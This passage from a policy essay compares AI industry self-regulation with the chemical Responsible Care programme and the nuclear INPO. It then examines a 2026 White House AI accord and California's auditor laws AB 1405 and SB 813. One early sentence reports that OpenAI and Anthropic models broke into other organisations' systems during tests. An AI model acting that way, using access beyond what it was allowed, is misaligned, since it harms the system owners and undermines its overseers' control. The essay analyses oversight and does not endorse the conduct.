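Of these activities, sharing information is probably the least vulnerable to free-riding. Anyone can read a published report, but only members receive the private warnings, so a company that never contributes risks losing them. The other members might hesitate to exclude it, because a careless developer that stopped receiving warnings would become more dangerous to everyone.

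A member that ignores the Forum's guidance faces no known penalty. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. If the Forum took any action against either, it did so privately. Its entry requirement offers some protection against companies joining just to look responsible, but under the same requirement the Forum should turn away the developers that most need supervision.

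### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself on a larger scale. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years, the programme did not require outsiders to check that members followed the codes.

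Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that American plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, so they could tell whether a company was cleaner or dirtier than others in its line of business and compare how fast members and non-members improved.

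Companies that were dirtier than expected were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that members improved more slowly. The association could truthfully say that its members' emissions had fallen, but emissions were falling at other companies too.

The study has limits. Many members belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, so they can't all have joined to deflect criticism. Non-members may also have copied the codes, in which case the comparison would understate the programme's effect. Still, the finding weakens the case that companies will improve simply because they sign the same promises.

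Later research found more mixed results. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that participation raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that it reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion is a disaster for the company as well as its neighbours, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI developers will probably cooperate better on preventing the theft of their models than on preventing harms that fall mainly on other people.

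### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it, so nobody can avoid its standards by staying out.

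The institute relies on peer inspection. Roughly every two years, a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant, watching employees work and asking why they do things as they do. The institute then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it has revealed them at private meetings of the chief executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the prospect of embarrassment in front of their peers motivated these executives.

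The title of Rees's book refers to the industry's shared fate. Executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against the whole industry. By law, every reactor owner must also contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident exceeds the operator's own liability insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires membership of the institute and has used its grades in setting premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a company money even if it doesn't mind the embarrassment.

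The institute has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent a scathing assessment of management to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and its top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped to remove the executives, but only after the shutdown had made keeping them too expensive.

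American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the early 1980s. The institute's share of the credit is uncertain, because the regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined the institute, leaving no non-members for comparison.

| Condition | Nuclear companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at one company harms the others | Yes | Partly: it may bring new laws for everyone, but rivals can also gain its customers |
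| Members compete little with each other | Yes when the institute began, since most had local monopolies | No |
| People who understand the work can inspect it | Yes, including staff from other companies | Partly: outside assessors can, but rivals would see trade secrets |
| An insurer charges more after a bad inspection | Yes | No insurer with a comparable role is known |
| A regulator can stop a careless member | Yes | Partly: the EU can restrict or recall a model, but no American agency licenses models |

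Competition is the hardest of these conditions to change. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and a rival that stands to gain from a company's troubles has less reason to help prevent them. Trade secrets are easier to handle because the same outside assessor can inspect several companies, as METR did in its pilot study of four developers. An assessor could grade each developer against a common standard and present the grades to all the chief executives together. But executives could tolerate bad grades, as Peach Bottom's managers did, if no regulator or insurer acted on them.

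### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the American government joined an arrangement of this kind without taking on a regulator's powers. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories therefore differ from the Frontier Model Forum's six members in 2024, which included Microsoft and Amazon but not Nvidia or xAI.

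As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls
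- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

In principle, this gives each board committee a source of information besides its executives. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can choose an auditor it likes, and two companies could pass audits that examined different things. The committees' independence will vary too. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

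Apart from OpenAI's embedded assessments, the signatories have mostly set dates since September. Officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the resulting timetable. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date. OpenAI already has such a committee, so it has little to do to meet this last commitment.

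The accord gives the companies' promises some of the authority of an elected president, which may make them seem more legitimate. It adds less to the companies' actual right to decide how much danger other people should face, because neither Congress nor the people at risk voted on the terms. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. A court might still penalize such a company if California's argument about misleading safety promises succeeds against OpenAI.

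The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could create legal trouble because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to limit what they sell. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Agreeing on how to test a model is probably less legally risky than agreeing on when to release it. This seriously limits joint bodies, because an agreement to delay releases is what would keep each company from rushing to match its rivals. Congress could remove the difficulty by permitting such agreements under public supervision or by requiring the delays by law.

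### California's two auditing laws

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of them, and SB 813, which creates a higher tier called independent verification organisations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the industry can't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

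From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law. Auditors can't take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't review their own earlier work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that each audit report must state whether the company followed its own internal safety standards. OpenAI's embedded assessors don't check this. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

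SB 813 requires the agency to publish criteria for choosing verification organisations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The company under review may pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The organisations must report every year on their methods and on funding changes that affect their independence. The law gave the agency until 2028 to prepare, but an executive order Newsom signed on 18 September brought the deadline for the criteria forward to May 2027. He also asked experts to consider stationing these organisations inside AI companies and creating a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

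The two laws make auditors much more accountable. They will also give people more reason to heed auditors who meet the criteria, because an elected legislature passed the laws and the criteria will be public. The laws do less to make developers accountable. The auditor gives the report to the company, so the public may never see it. Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor, so a developer with something to hide can decline to be audited. Illinois, by contrast, has passed a law that requires safety audits.

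California's main incentive for a company to volunteer is a clause on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as quoted in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This could attract companies that expect to be sued. They would have reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a strict one's report would give the plaintiffs evidence. The rules on auditors' independence will therefore matter most for these companies.

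The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, objected that the clause might make companies feel obliged to get voluntary audits. People who want developers audited would see that as an advantage. The association's stronger objection was that the law sets few minimum qualifications for verification organisations, so a state designation could lend credibility to auditors who haven't earned it.

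### Who captures whom?

Capture occurs when a body meant to restrain an industry comes to serve it. The worry is greater when the state endorses a private body, because companies can then gain public authority for rules they wrote themselves. The accord's signatories will set standards at their own meetings, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law over time. Six large companies might choose standards that suit what they already do, or that smaller competitors can't afford. They have had private access to officials before. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described a White House meeting with leading AI companies about rules for advanced models, and smaller developers were unhappy that the rulebook stayed secret.

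In 2025, SB 813 would have let private organisations certify models, and certification would have given developers a legal defence in lawsuits over injuries. Legislators weakened that defence and finally reduced it to the clause on relevance, which was a loss for the industry. But they also dropped a later plan for a state commission on AI standards, along with provisions for the state to write its own safety standards. The Business Software Alliance welcomed that change in a letter the next day, though it still opposed the bill.

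AB 1405 also became weaker. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterwards therefore has a reason to be lenient.

These changes don't prove capture, since legislators may have had good reasons for them and the industry was divided. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills while the association opposed them. An association's position is therefore weak evidence of what any one member wants, and a member can benefit from its association's lobbying while publicly taking the opposite position.

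Defenders of these arrangements can reply that nobody can write sensible standards for advanced models without the people who build them. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, and competitors have a motive to expose a rule that favours one of them. That motive guards well against favouritism but poorly against rules that are too lenient for all of them. The safety experts may object to such rules, but the agency need only consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate".

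Private arrangements can also become stricter over time. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began by agreement among the banks and later became binding law. Financial auditors, like California's AI auditors, are paid by the companies they examine. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the financial auditors. AI may not follow the same path, and Congress acted only after an enormous fraud. But both examples suggest that industry involvement is tolerable if a public authority can see how the private body works and overrule it.

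California's laws come closer to this than the accord does, because the agency must publish its criteria and can remove auditors. The accord's signatories could narrow the gap without waiting for Congress by publishing their draft standards before the January deadline, inviting comments from smaller developers and from people the models might harm, and recording which objections they rejected and why. If they give the government only a finished standard, legislators will have to rely on the companies that wrote it to explain what was left out.
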